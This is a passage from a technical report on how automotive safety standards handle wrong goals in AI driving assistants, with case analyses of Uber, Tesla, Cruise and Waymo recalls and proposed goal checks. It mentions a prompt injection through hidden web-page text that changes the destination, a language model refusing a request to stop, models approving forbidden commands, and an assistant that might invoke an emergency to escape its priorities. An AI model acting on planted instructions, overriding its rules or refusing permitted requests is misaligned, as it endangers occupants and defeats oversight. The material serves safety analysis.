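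Several parts of the text of ISO 21448 support this argument. Its definition of a driving policy concerns which actions are acceptable, which goes well beyond what a sensor can detect. Its definition of a scenario mentions "goals and values", and its example of a value is to "prioritize safety of pedestrians over avoiding monetary damage", which is a rule for resolving a conflict between goals. The introduction lists decision-making algorithms and "divergent human expectations" among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour. The standard also has separate sections on analysing and verifying planning algorithms, and it allows for some insufficiencies still being unknown when the car goes on sale.

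*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) contains an analysis that could serve as a template. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden behind one of them. The car does not anticipate the pedestrian because nobody included hidden areas in its specification. This omission is the insufficiency of specification, and the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area is the triggering condition. The proposed remedy is to add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be in them. The ordinary SOTIF method finds both the cause and a remedy, even though the failure looks like one of judgement because a careful human driver would slow down.

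The same method works for the shortened headway. The triggering condition is a driver in a hurry, and the remedy is a safe minimum gap.

Regulators are also working with the existing standards. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a draft by the United Nations group on AI in vehicles. The draft treats specification as one of the stages where AI risks arise and draws its risk management practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates. The group plans to submit a formal document in June 2027. A separate standard for goals could duplicate this work and start new disputes about where each standard ends, like those over faults and insufficiencies.

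### Testing the premises

ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality of the vehicle. For motorway automation, engineers can write most of that specification before release. For the trip assistant, they can specify only the tools, because the assistant composes each task after the driver makes a request. An assistant with 12 tools and five-step plans can produce 12⁵, or 248,832, tool sequences, not counting different destinations and times.

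A system's goal can be wrong in more situations than anyone can list. Engineers already face this problem with cameras, and they deal with it by sampling scenes and monitoring cars in use. Judging the samples is harder for goals. People who watch a recording can usually agree on whether there was a truck in the lane, but they may disagree on whether saving eleven minutes justified a smaller gap, and only the driver knows what "pull over here" meant.

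ISO's notion of intended behaviour does not supply the missing reference because it depends on the developer's view, which ISO notes might not match what the driver expects. An assistant could therefore behave exactly as its developer intended and still misread the driver. On the related problem of language models, *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) argues that SOTIF acknowledges uncertainty but leaves open how engineers should expose, compare and audit ambiguities of meaning.

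The definition of a scenario includes "goals and values", which ISO describes as conditional parameters of the intended functionality. Engineers supply these when they describe a scenario, and can use them to record a goal, but the definition includes no test of whether the vehicle has adopted the right one.

The claim that every wrong goal reflects an insufficient specification is also too easy to make with hindsight, because after any accident somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented it. The claim is useful only if engineers could have found that requirement beforehand. They could have found one for the hidden pedestrian, because parked cars and pedestrians are common on the roads where the car will drive, but an assistant's plans are much harder to foresee.

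ISO 21448 may not cover the assistant itself, but it clearly covers the motorway automation that carries out the assistant's choices. The objection that the standard doesn't apply is therefore weak for any goal that changes how the car drives. The standard applies where safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms. An assistant that works from speech, a calendar and web pages is not an obvious fit, although the standard's introduction mentions systems that sense the inside of the vehicle, which could include a microphone.

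Deliberate abuse is a clearer gap. ISO 21448 excludes it, and its definition of misuse also leaves out use intended to cause harm. This is reasonable for a steering wheel, which cannot detect why someone is turning it. A language model can often recognise a dangerous request, so its manufacturer has an opportunity to prevent the harm. A manufacturer can still make the assistant refuse to tailgate, but the standard does not require it. It is also hard to say what clearly violates the intended use of an assistant that accepts any sentence.

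ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, and refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. The hidden text on the parking page would probably fall under that standard. But untrusted input is not always an attack. If the microphone picks up a radio advertisement that says "turn around and head for our showroom", the assistant might change the destination although nobody tried to deceive it. ISO 21448 would apply if the new route created a hazard.

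Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are concerned with physical harm. The assistant might book non-refundable parking for €90 on the wrong day, tell an operator where the driver lives, or take a street closed to private cars. If nobody can get hurt, each of these errors is rated S0 (no injuries) and dropped from the analysis. Arguably, such losses are a matter for consumer, privacy and traffic law, not a safety standard. But the same misread request that leads to a wasted booking could on another day lead to a stop on the hard shoulder, so an analysis that sets aside the booking may miss an early sign of a physical hazard.

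| Goal error | Position under ISO 21448 | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable request | Excluded if it is clear, deliberate abuse | A rule for refusing |
| Misread request | Covered if hazardous, but without a reference for the driver's meaning | A rule for when to ask |
| Proxy that departs from what was meant | Covered if hazardous | A better measure of the outcome |
| Badly resolved conflict | Covered if hazardous, but the manufacturer chooses the ranking | An agreed order of priorities |
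| Goal altered by untrusted input | Attacks excluded, accidents covered if hazardous | Limits on which sources may set a goal |

The argument is strongest for proxies, because engineers choose a reward function before release and can inspect it and calculate its trade-offs. It is weakest for requests, because they arrive after the specification is finished.

### Specifying how goals may be formed

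A defender of ISO 21448 could reasonably reply that the specification can state how the assistant is allowed to form goals instead of listing every goal. Any goal formed in another way would then violate the specification.

*Soteria* (2026), a method for planning with language-model agents, shows what such a specification could look like. Each tool has a contract, with one condition on its inputs and another on its results. Further rules, written in formal logic, govern the sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that reservation. The user later gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the rules apply whatever the task is.

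For the trip assistant, a contract could restrict the headway tool to values of at least two seconds. A sequence rule could allow a new destination only after the driver has confirmed it:

∀ *c*₁: (SetDestination, *x*). ∃ *c*₂: (DriverConfirms, *x*). *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁

The rule requires every call that sets a destination *x* to come after a confirmation of the same *x*. It is not specific to airports or parking, but it would block the hidden instruction on the web page as long as only the driver can trigger a confirmation.

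A complete specification of goal formation would need at least the following:

- a list of the outcomes the assistant may pursue, and of who may authorise each one
- a rule for when an unclear request requires a question, and what the car does while it waits for the answer
- an order of priorities, with limits that no gain in time or comfort can override
- a distinction between sources that may set goals and sources that may only supply facts
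- a record of the current goal in a form that other software can read
- an acceptable rate of wrong goals, and a method of measuring it

The order of priorities has to be stricter than a set of weights. With weights, a large enough time saving can always outweigh a reduction in the safety margin, as in the PDMS calculation. A fixed limit prevents this, but it also applies when an exception would be justified, such as during a medical emergency. The engineers would also have to define the exceptions and decide who may invoke them.

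Someone or something also has to check that the assistant follows the rules. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) argues against leaving this to the agent, because the same model would then act under a specification and judge its own compliance. The paper instead proposes that the agent only suggest changes and that separate software use evidence to decide whether to accept them. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* applies a similar division to assistants in cars.

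Measuring how often the assistant gets the goal wrong would take a lot of work. By the 3/*T* rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misreads at most one request in 100,000 requires 300,000 requests without an error. At one minute per request, a person would need 5,000 hours to judge them all, and the judges would also have to ask the drivers what they meant. Developers can test an updated detector on old recordings, but a new version of the assistant may ask different questions and receive different answers, so part of the work would have to start again.

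*Soteria* also shows the limit of the approach. It keeps the safety rules, which can be the same for every task, separate from a task-specific test of usefulness. That test checks whether the final state of the world is the one the user intended, for example whether the right reservation has been cancelled. The assistant could confirm the destination, keep a two-second gap and follow every other rule, and still take the driver to the wrong one of a city's two airports because the driver confirmed a name without listening closely. Engineers can specify in advance which goals are forbidden and which need permission, but not what each driver will mean.

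The reply is therefore partly right. If a manufacturer wrote such a specification, ISO 21448 would offer a sound process for finding gaps in it and testing the resulting hazards. But the manufacturer would have to supply the permissions, priorities and trusted sources, since ISO 21448 does not provide them. The extra layer could be a supplement to ISO 21448 instead of a separate standard.

### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

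ISO/PAS 8800 covers this subject as value alignment, which Feakins and colleagues quote it as defining as "AI system behaviour is aligned with human values and with the expected human intent". The full definition ends with "of the system", which leaves it unclear whose intent counts. The driver intends to catch a flight, while the manufacturer intends the assistant to help drivers within safe limits.

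The word "values" is also imprecise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that AI guidelines too often describe values in general language and leave developers to interpret them, which can produce inconsistent results. One manufacturer could interpret "respect for the user" as doing what the driver asks, and another as protecting the driver from a hasty decision. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), alignment research rarely tries to define values.

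ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five methods. Feakins and colleagues match each to current practice with language models. The table applies the methods to the trip assistant.

| Method | Possible use for the trip assistant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Testers try to talk the assistant into tailgating | It can find errors but cannot prove that none remain |
| Ethical framework | The manufacturer justifies whose interests count and how much | Engineers must turn the result into limits for the car |
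| Value specification | Written instructions forbid trading safety for time | The model may not follow them |
| Reward modelling | People compare plans, and their ratings train the model | It is expensive and needs access to the model's training |
| Robustness testing | Testers word the same request in many ways and compare the plans | The assistant may be wrong every time |

Feakins and colleagues classify the first three as qualitative and the last two as quantitative. Several are hard for a carmaker to use. The AI company that develops a model usually does the reward modelling, and a carmaker that buys access to a closed model controls neither its data nor its training. Value specification is easier, because the carmaker can write instructions in plain text. But Feakins and colleagues note that critics have compared this safeguard to "a fox guarding the henhouse", and that it remains untested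 in safety-critical settings.

They object to the few short sections because many developers of general-purpose AI regard value alignment as essential to safety. Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument from three of the available controls: choosing a suitable model, evaluating it and adding guardrails. The argument remained incomplete, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. In their Talk2Drive experiment, one model refused a request to stop.

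The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft supports the complaint about length. The section "Alignment of intention" takes up about a page, and the published document is 172 pages long. The section is in an annex that also covers redundancy, training methods and changes to the model. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

There are reasons for keeping the treatment short. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover particular AI methods in detail, and detailed rules for language models might have been out of date within a year. Much of the document concerns components such as detectors, for which "aligned with human values" adds little to a requirement to find pedestrians. The definition matters far more for an assistant that chooses between arriving on time and keeping a safe gap.

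The planned ISO 8800 series could improve on it. The committee could state in the vocabulary part whose intent the definition refers to. The general requirements in part 2 would have to suit both a trip assistant and a truck detector.

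## Accidents and recalls sorted by kind of failure

Most of the failures described so far are hypothetical. Investigation reports and recall filings describe real ones, which we can sort by asking what change would have prevented each event. The change might be a repair that makes the system match its specification (ISO 26262), better perception or a fuller specification (ISO 21448), or a different aim or ranking of aims. Where more than one change would have worked, reasonable engineers can disagree about the classification.

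In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The legal term "defect" covers all three kinds of failure. Manufacturers write the filings, so the stated cause is the company's own account.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

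| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
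| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

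The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the delay worked as designed, so nothing appears to have malfunctioned. An engineer could still argue that discarding the positions was a systematic fault, since no sensible specification would require a tracker to do that.

The function's specification was insufficient because it left out people away from crossings, and its unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment would have prevented the crash. The scenario search in ISO 21448 is the step most likely to have caught the problem, since people cross roads away from crossings in every city. But in March 2018, ISO had not yet published any document on SOTIF.

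The braking delay supports a rival classification, because Uber had two reasonable aims, avoiding needless emergency stops and reducing harm, and arguably ranked them badly. Braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed only to roughly 50 km/h. After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision, and to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

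NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That makes the distraction foreseeable misuse, so the event still falls within the scope of ISO 21448.

### Tesla's rolling stops, 2022

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to some drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. It let the car pass through a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 9 km/h (5.6 mph), without stopping. Tesla lists the conditions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to enable the function, visibility had to be sufficient, and no road entering the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not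 met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function.

The software did what its designers chose, so nothing malfunctioned here. Whether the function was good enough is harder to judge. A car at 9 km/h can stop in about 1.6 metres, including the distance it travels during half a second of processing. A manufacturer could apply ISO 21448, conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable under those conditions, and release the function.

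The answer to the third question is clearer. A stop sign requires a complete stop, and neither Tesla nor the driver who enabled the setting had the authority to waive that. A review of whether each driving policy was authorised would have caught the problem before release.

Tesla's engineers considered the stop sign and wrote detailed conditions for driving past it without stopping, so a search for forgotten scenarios would not have addressed the problem. A defender of ISO 21448 could still call the specification insufficient, since a complete one would have included the duty to stop. That argument is stronger here than for a trip assistant, because the rule existed long before the software and anyone could have looked it up.

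### A software error for contrast, April 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, recalled its software twice in 2023. The first recall is the closest of the events here to an ordinary software fault. NHTSA, the regulator, titled it *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), where ADS stands for automated driving system. After a collision, Cruise found that its software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. Cruise had finished installing an update by 25 March, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*.

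Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (3 April 2023) links the problem to particular software versions on 300 systems. That suggests a systematic fault, which engineers can find and then remove in the next version. ISO 26262's controls on software development and testing would normally be expected to catch it.

On the rival view, predicting how a bus will bend is a matter of performance, so a wrong prediction is an insufficiency. The link to particular versions does not rule this out, because a new version can perform worse without containing a bug in the usual sense. Even this example is harder to classify than the flipped bit on the way to the airport.

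### The Cruise collision in San Francisco, October 2023

The second recall followed a much more serious event. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

1. A pedestrian walked across the Cruise car's lane against a red signal. While she was in the lane, the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h, because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived.
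2. Oncoming traffic blocked her path and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise car's predictions were consistent with a collision between the two, but the software did not consider that possibility.
3. The Nissan hit her. About two seconds later she entered the Cruise car's lane, some 6.5 metres ahead of it. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car began to brake only just before impact and hit her at 30 km/h.
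4. The collision detection software wrongly recorded a side impact. A front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath.
5. A twentieth of a second later, the car started to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, and stopped when the software detected that a wheel was slipping.

Pulling over is normally safe because it takes a damaged car out of traffic and brings it to a minimal risk condition. Cruise had designed the software to choose between pulling over and staying put, depending on the type of collision. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the regulator on 2 November, Cruise acknowledged that the car should have stayed put.

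Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, identified no hardware or software failure, but it did find a location error. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the car failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. An engineer could cite this error to defend a classification under ISO 26262, because the car departed from Cruise's intended response to this kind of collision.

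However, the departure began with limits on what the sensors could see. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of much of the area just in front of the car, and the software had lost track of the woman before impact. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them. These are performance insufficiencies, and the triggering condition is a person low on the ground directly in front of the car.

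Test driving alone might not have exposed the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so even at the higher rate, the chance of seeing no such collision was better than even. The deliberate scenario search in ISO 21448 would have been a better way to find the problem.

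On the third question, pulling over was an acceptable aim given the minor side impact that the software had recorded. A goal check that relied on the same record would therefore have approved the manoeuvre. The check would have needed separate evidence, such as the camera image or a person's judgement, to stop the manoeuvre. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving by then.

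Either of two changes would have prevented the dragging. The first is to recognise the collision correctly, and Cruise said that with its updated software the car would have stayed still. The second is to leave perception unchanged but forbid the car to move after hitting something until it has established where everyone is. Koopman recommends such a rule, including a brief wait for remote assistance. He suggests that criticism of stranded driverless cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved so soon.

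The main failure was still a functional insufficiency, because the design already included the right response and the car did not select it. But the design also gave too little weight to uncertainty. The software had recently tracked a pedestrian a few metres away and then lost track of her, which was reason enough to wait. An engineer could reasonably call this a badly resolved conflict between clearing the road and protecting people.

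The earlier acceleration raises a separate question about goals. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crossing. The car correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the lane in time, but it still prioritised progress over the legally required caution.

Classification also depends on a complete record. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the pull-over and the dragging. Anyone who classified the crash from those two reports would have missed the second half of it. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 and noted in *Automated Driving System* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations.

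### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had also designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes how these two requirements conflicted.

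In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software version that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the path. On 22 September, one car slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus, then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 systems. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

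The software appears to have run as written, but it was not good enough, because its new prediction method produced false findings that a car was blocking a bus. Those findings should have been harmless, since other cars should wait for a school bus showing its stop arm whether or not they are in its way. However, the software gave avoiding an obstruction priority over staying stationary. Waymo's remedy removed that priority. A goal check on the order of priorities would have caught the error before any change in prediction exposed it.

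There is also a good argument that the older standards could have caught this problem. Earlier versions of the feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour, so the new version made the cars worse at something they used to do correctly. The repeat tests that ISO 26262 requires after a change might have revealed the problem if they had replayed earlier school bus encounters, and engineers following ISO 21448 could have run the same tests.

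Comparisons with human drivers are less helpful for checking a car's priorities. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the software update had made its cars better than people in these situations. Such a comparison can support an acceptance criterion, but a car can illegally pass fewer school buses than people do and still have its priorities in the wrong order.

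The ranking may not have been the whole cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It also mentions 19 violations in Austin, Texas, but these are a poor guide to the later incidents, because an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, had already cited 19 to Waymo on 24 November 2025, a week after the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the later incidents turn out to have another cause, such as failing to recognise the stop arm, they would belong under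 ISO 21448.

### Flood water and roadworks, 2026

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show that the classification can depend on what the car detected. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it stopped operating where and when flooding was likely on faster roads.

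The detection worked, but the response to possible deep water on a fast road was incomplete, so the failure is best classified as an insufficient specification. ISO 21448 also provides for the interim remedy of restricting the ODD. An engineer could argue instead that the car's software gave progress priority over caution. The right classification depends on whether the engineers had weighed the two aims or had never considered the case, which the filing does not show.

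The other recall concerned motorway roadworks and covered 3,871 systems. NHTSA says Waymo reported it on 12 June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April when its cars did not recognise signs closing a slip road and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these events to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

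The Phoenix events are performance insufficiencies. For the Bay Area events, the "and/or" leaves both explanations open. Engineers could distinguish them by checking each car's log to see whether the software had registered the roadworks. If it had and the car entered anyway, the ranking was wrong; if it hadn't, the perception was insufficient. Waymo's update improves the recognition of roadworks, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

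### Events against layers

In the table, "main" marks the layer most likely to have caught the failure, and "arguable" marks a classification a reasonable engineer could defend.

| Event | Malfunction (ISO 26262) | Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Wrong goal (no automotive standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Arguable: discarded earlier positions | Main: unstable classification, no provision for people away from crossings | Arguable: delayed braking to avoid false alarms |
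| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | No | Arguable: specification omitted the duty to stop | Main: designers chose to pass stop signs |
| Cruise, articulated vehicles, April 2023 | Main: error in particular software versions | Arguable: poor prediction | No |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Arguable: departed from the intended response | Main: misjudged the impact | Arguable: moved while a person was unaccounted for |
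| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Arguable: inadequate tests after a change | Arguable: false findings of an obstruction | Main: clearing the way ranked above waiting |
| Waymo, flood water, 2026 | No | Main: incomplete response to deep water | Arguable: progress ranked above caution |
| Waymo, roadworks, 2026 | No | Main: missed signs and roadworks | Arguable for the Bay Area: other hazards ranked too high |

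The table lists selected examples, so it does not show how common each kind of failure is. Including recalls for worn wiring or leaking brakes, for instance, would add many rows with "main" in the first column.

The Tesla and Waymo school bus recalls show that goals chosen by designers have already failed in service. Neither case involved a language model or a goal formed during a trip. In both cases, engineers set the policy before release and could have reviewed it then.

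Every event in the table could also plausibly belong to more than one layer, so correcting one layer can hide a weakness in another. If Waymo had only restored its old prediction method, its cars would probably have gone back to waiting for school buses, but the wrong ranking would have remained in the software until another change exposed it.

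## Methods for checking an agent's goals

Most checks on the trip assistant's goals have to run during the trip, because engineers cannot review those goals before release the way they could have reviewed the policies behind the Tesla and Waymo recalls. Researchers have proposed checks at several points between the driver's request and the braking command.

### From a sentence to a confirmed goal

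Software can only check a goal in a form it can read, so the first step is to turn the passenger's speech into an explicit goal. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car that reduces every request to "fast", "comfort" or "stop". One language model chooses the label, a second checks for conflicts between the label and the car's actions, and a third explains any conflict to the passenger.

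Reducing a passenger's request to one of three labels makes it easy to check but discards much of its meaning. "I have to catch a five o'clock flight" would become "fast", and no later check could tell whether the car was heading for the right terminal. The label also hides a decision about headway that a passenger who asks for "fast" has not knowingly agreed to. During training, the reward for following distance is highest at a headway of about 1.3 seconds (counting the length of the car in front), because it is based on recordings of human drivers.

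Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, keep more of the request. They use Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It answers four questions about each request:

- Does it explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law?
- Is it unrelated to driving?
- How aggressively does it ask the car to drive, on a scale from 0 to 4?
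- Which manoeuvre does it ask for, if any?

The system refuses a request if the probability of a "yes" to the first question is at least 0.8, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It ignores requests that are probably unrelated to driving and carries out the rest. It sends each accepted request to the driving software both in the passenger's words and in a standard form, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic". In a simulated test on ten traffic scenes, sending only the passenger's words cut the share of requests fulfilled from 90 to 65 per cent. The study does not show how well clarification works, because nobody answered the clarifying questions in the simulation and the car treated held requests as refused.

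Whether a spoken command is acceptable can depend on who gives it and on the state of the vehicle. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language model the transcribed command, the speaker's role, whether the car has authenticated the speaker, the state of the vehicle and the available tools. The model chooses one of seven decisions: execute, refuse, clarify, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver's manual controls, respond to an emergency, or make no tool call because the car lacks the function. If a passenger says "unlock all doors", the model should ask for confirmation when the car is parked and refuse when it is travelling at motorway speed. All five models tested approved some commands that they should not have, so the researchers recommend a separate layer that enforces permissions.

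Confirmation protects against errors in the earlier steps. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that a transcription error can change an instruction without the passenger noticing. If the assistant read the sentence back, the passenger could catch a misheard word but not a misunderstood request. Stating the consequences would be more useful: "I'll drive to the north terminal and keep the usual gap, and we'll arrive eleven minutes late. Is that all right?"

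Eslami and Yu (2025) point out in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* that users overwhelmed by too many questions give rushed or inconsistent answers, which the system then treats as reliable. Software can verify that the assistant asked and the driver said yes, but according to *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, it cannot verify whether the question was necessary.

The agent also has to keep a confirmed goal up to date. *doPlan* (2026), a dataset for planning with passenger instructions, treats a request as context that the planner has to keep and revise throughout the drive. "Stop at the services after the bridge" should not make the car brake until it has crossed the bridge, and "reach the terminal by a quarter past four" should lapse if the airline delays the flight. In Qu and colleagues' system, each new command replaces the last, so if a carsick passenger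 asks for gentle driving and later for a lane change, the car may stop driving gently.

### Ranking the rules

Once the goal is explicit, the assistant proposes plans to achieve it, and other software can test those plans against ranked rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a method for this at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority.

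A rulebook can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave two rules unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an unranked pair.

Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if the following holds for every rule *r*:

if *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), then some higher-ranked rule *r*′ has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

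A plan may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. Here are three plans for the trip to the airport. The first rule measures how far the headway falls below two seconds, and it outranks the other two. The rulebook does not rank lateness against cost.

| Plan | Headway shortfall | Lateness | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: motorway, brisk style | 1 second | 6 minutes | None |
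| B: motorway, relaxed style | None | 11 minutes | None |
| C: toll road, relaxed style | None | 3 minutes | €8 |

B beats A, because A saves five minutes but violates the more important rule. C beats A for the same reason. Neither B nor C beats the other, since B arrives later and C costs more. Censi and colleagues leave such choices to the developer, who could have the assistant ask the driver whenever the rulebook doesn't rank two options. Here it would ask whether the driver wants to pay €8 to arrive eight minutes earlier.

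A weighted score would give a different result. With 1 penalty point per minute late, 4 per second of missing headway and half a point per euro, A scores 10, B scores 11 and C scores 7. With this score, the car chooses A if the toll road closes, giving up a second of headway to save five minutes. Under the rulebook, it chooses B, however late B makes it.

This strictness can also produce silly results. A plan that briefly falls a tenth of a second short would rank below one that misses the flight, so engineers need to build a tolerance into the rule. Similarly, Censi and colleagues note that if a speed-limit rule records only whether the car exceeded the limit, a car that has already done so gains nothing by slowing down. They suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or by how much.

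Rulebooks are useful for goals that are added during a trip because, as Censi and colleagues prove, a new rule placed below all the others never reverses an existing strict preference. The driver's wishes can therefore go at the bottom. If the driver is in a hurry, the car can choose the faster of two equally safe plans, but it cannot shorten its headway to save time. The theorem does not protect against a misread wish, which would enter the rulebook in the same place and influence the car's choices just as much.

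An agent needs more than one ranking of its priorities to handle exceptions. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, allows an ambulance on duty to put progress above some road rules, such as driving with the flow of traffic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a method that adds exceptions in layers, so that a car may carefully cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle. Something other than the trip assistant should authorise a change of ranking, because an assistant that could decide for itself that a late passenger was an emergency could avoid its usual ranking whenever that ranking prevented what it was trying to do.

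Choosing the order of the rules can also be controversial. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car that cannot stop in time must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. Ideally, they would like national regulations to set such priorities after public debate.

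The original method compares outcomes as if the planner knew them. In practice every plan carries some risk of a collision, and a rulebook that treated any risk as a violation would rank staying parked above driving. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the method to uncertain outcomes.

### A gate in front of vehicle control

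A language model may not follow the ranked rules it is given. Qu and colleagues instructed Jev to avoid any action that their software predicts will be dangerous if a safe one exists. In their main simulation, Jev did not follow this instruction in 1.3 per cent of the decisions where it applied. Separate software, called a gate, can block such an action.

Eslami and Yu divide the work between two agents and a safety check. The Personal Agent talks to the user and turns requests into goals, without specifying manoeuvres. The Driving Strategy Agent turns these goals into proposals, such as a lane change, a route preference or a change in spacing. The safety check approves each proposal, sends it back for revision or substitutes a more cautious one. Neither agent can command the brakes or steering directly, and no single part can interpret a request, plan the response and authorise it.

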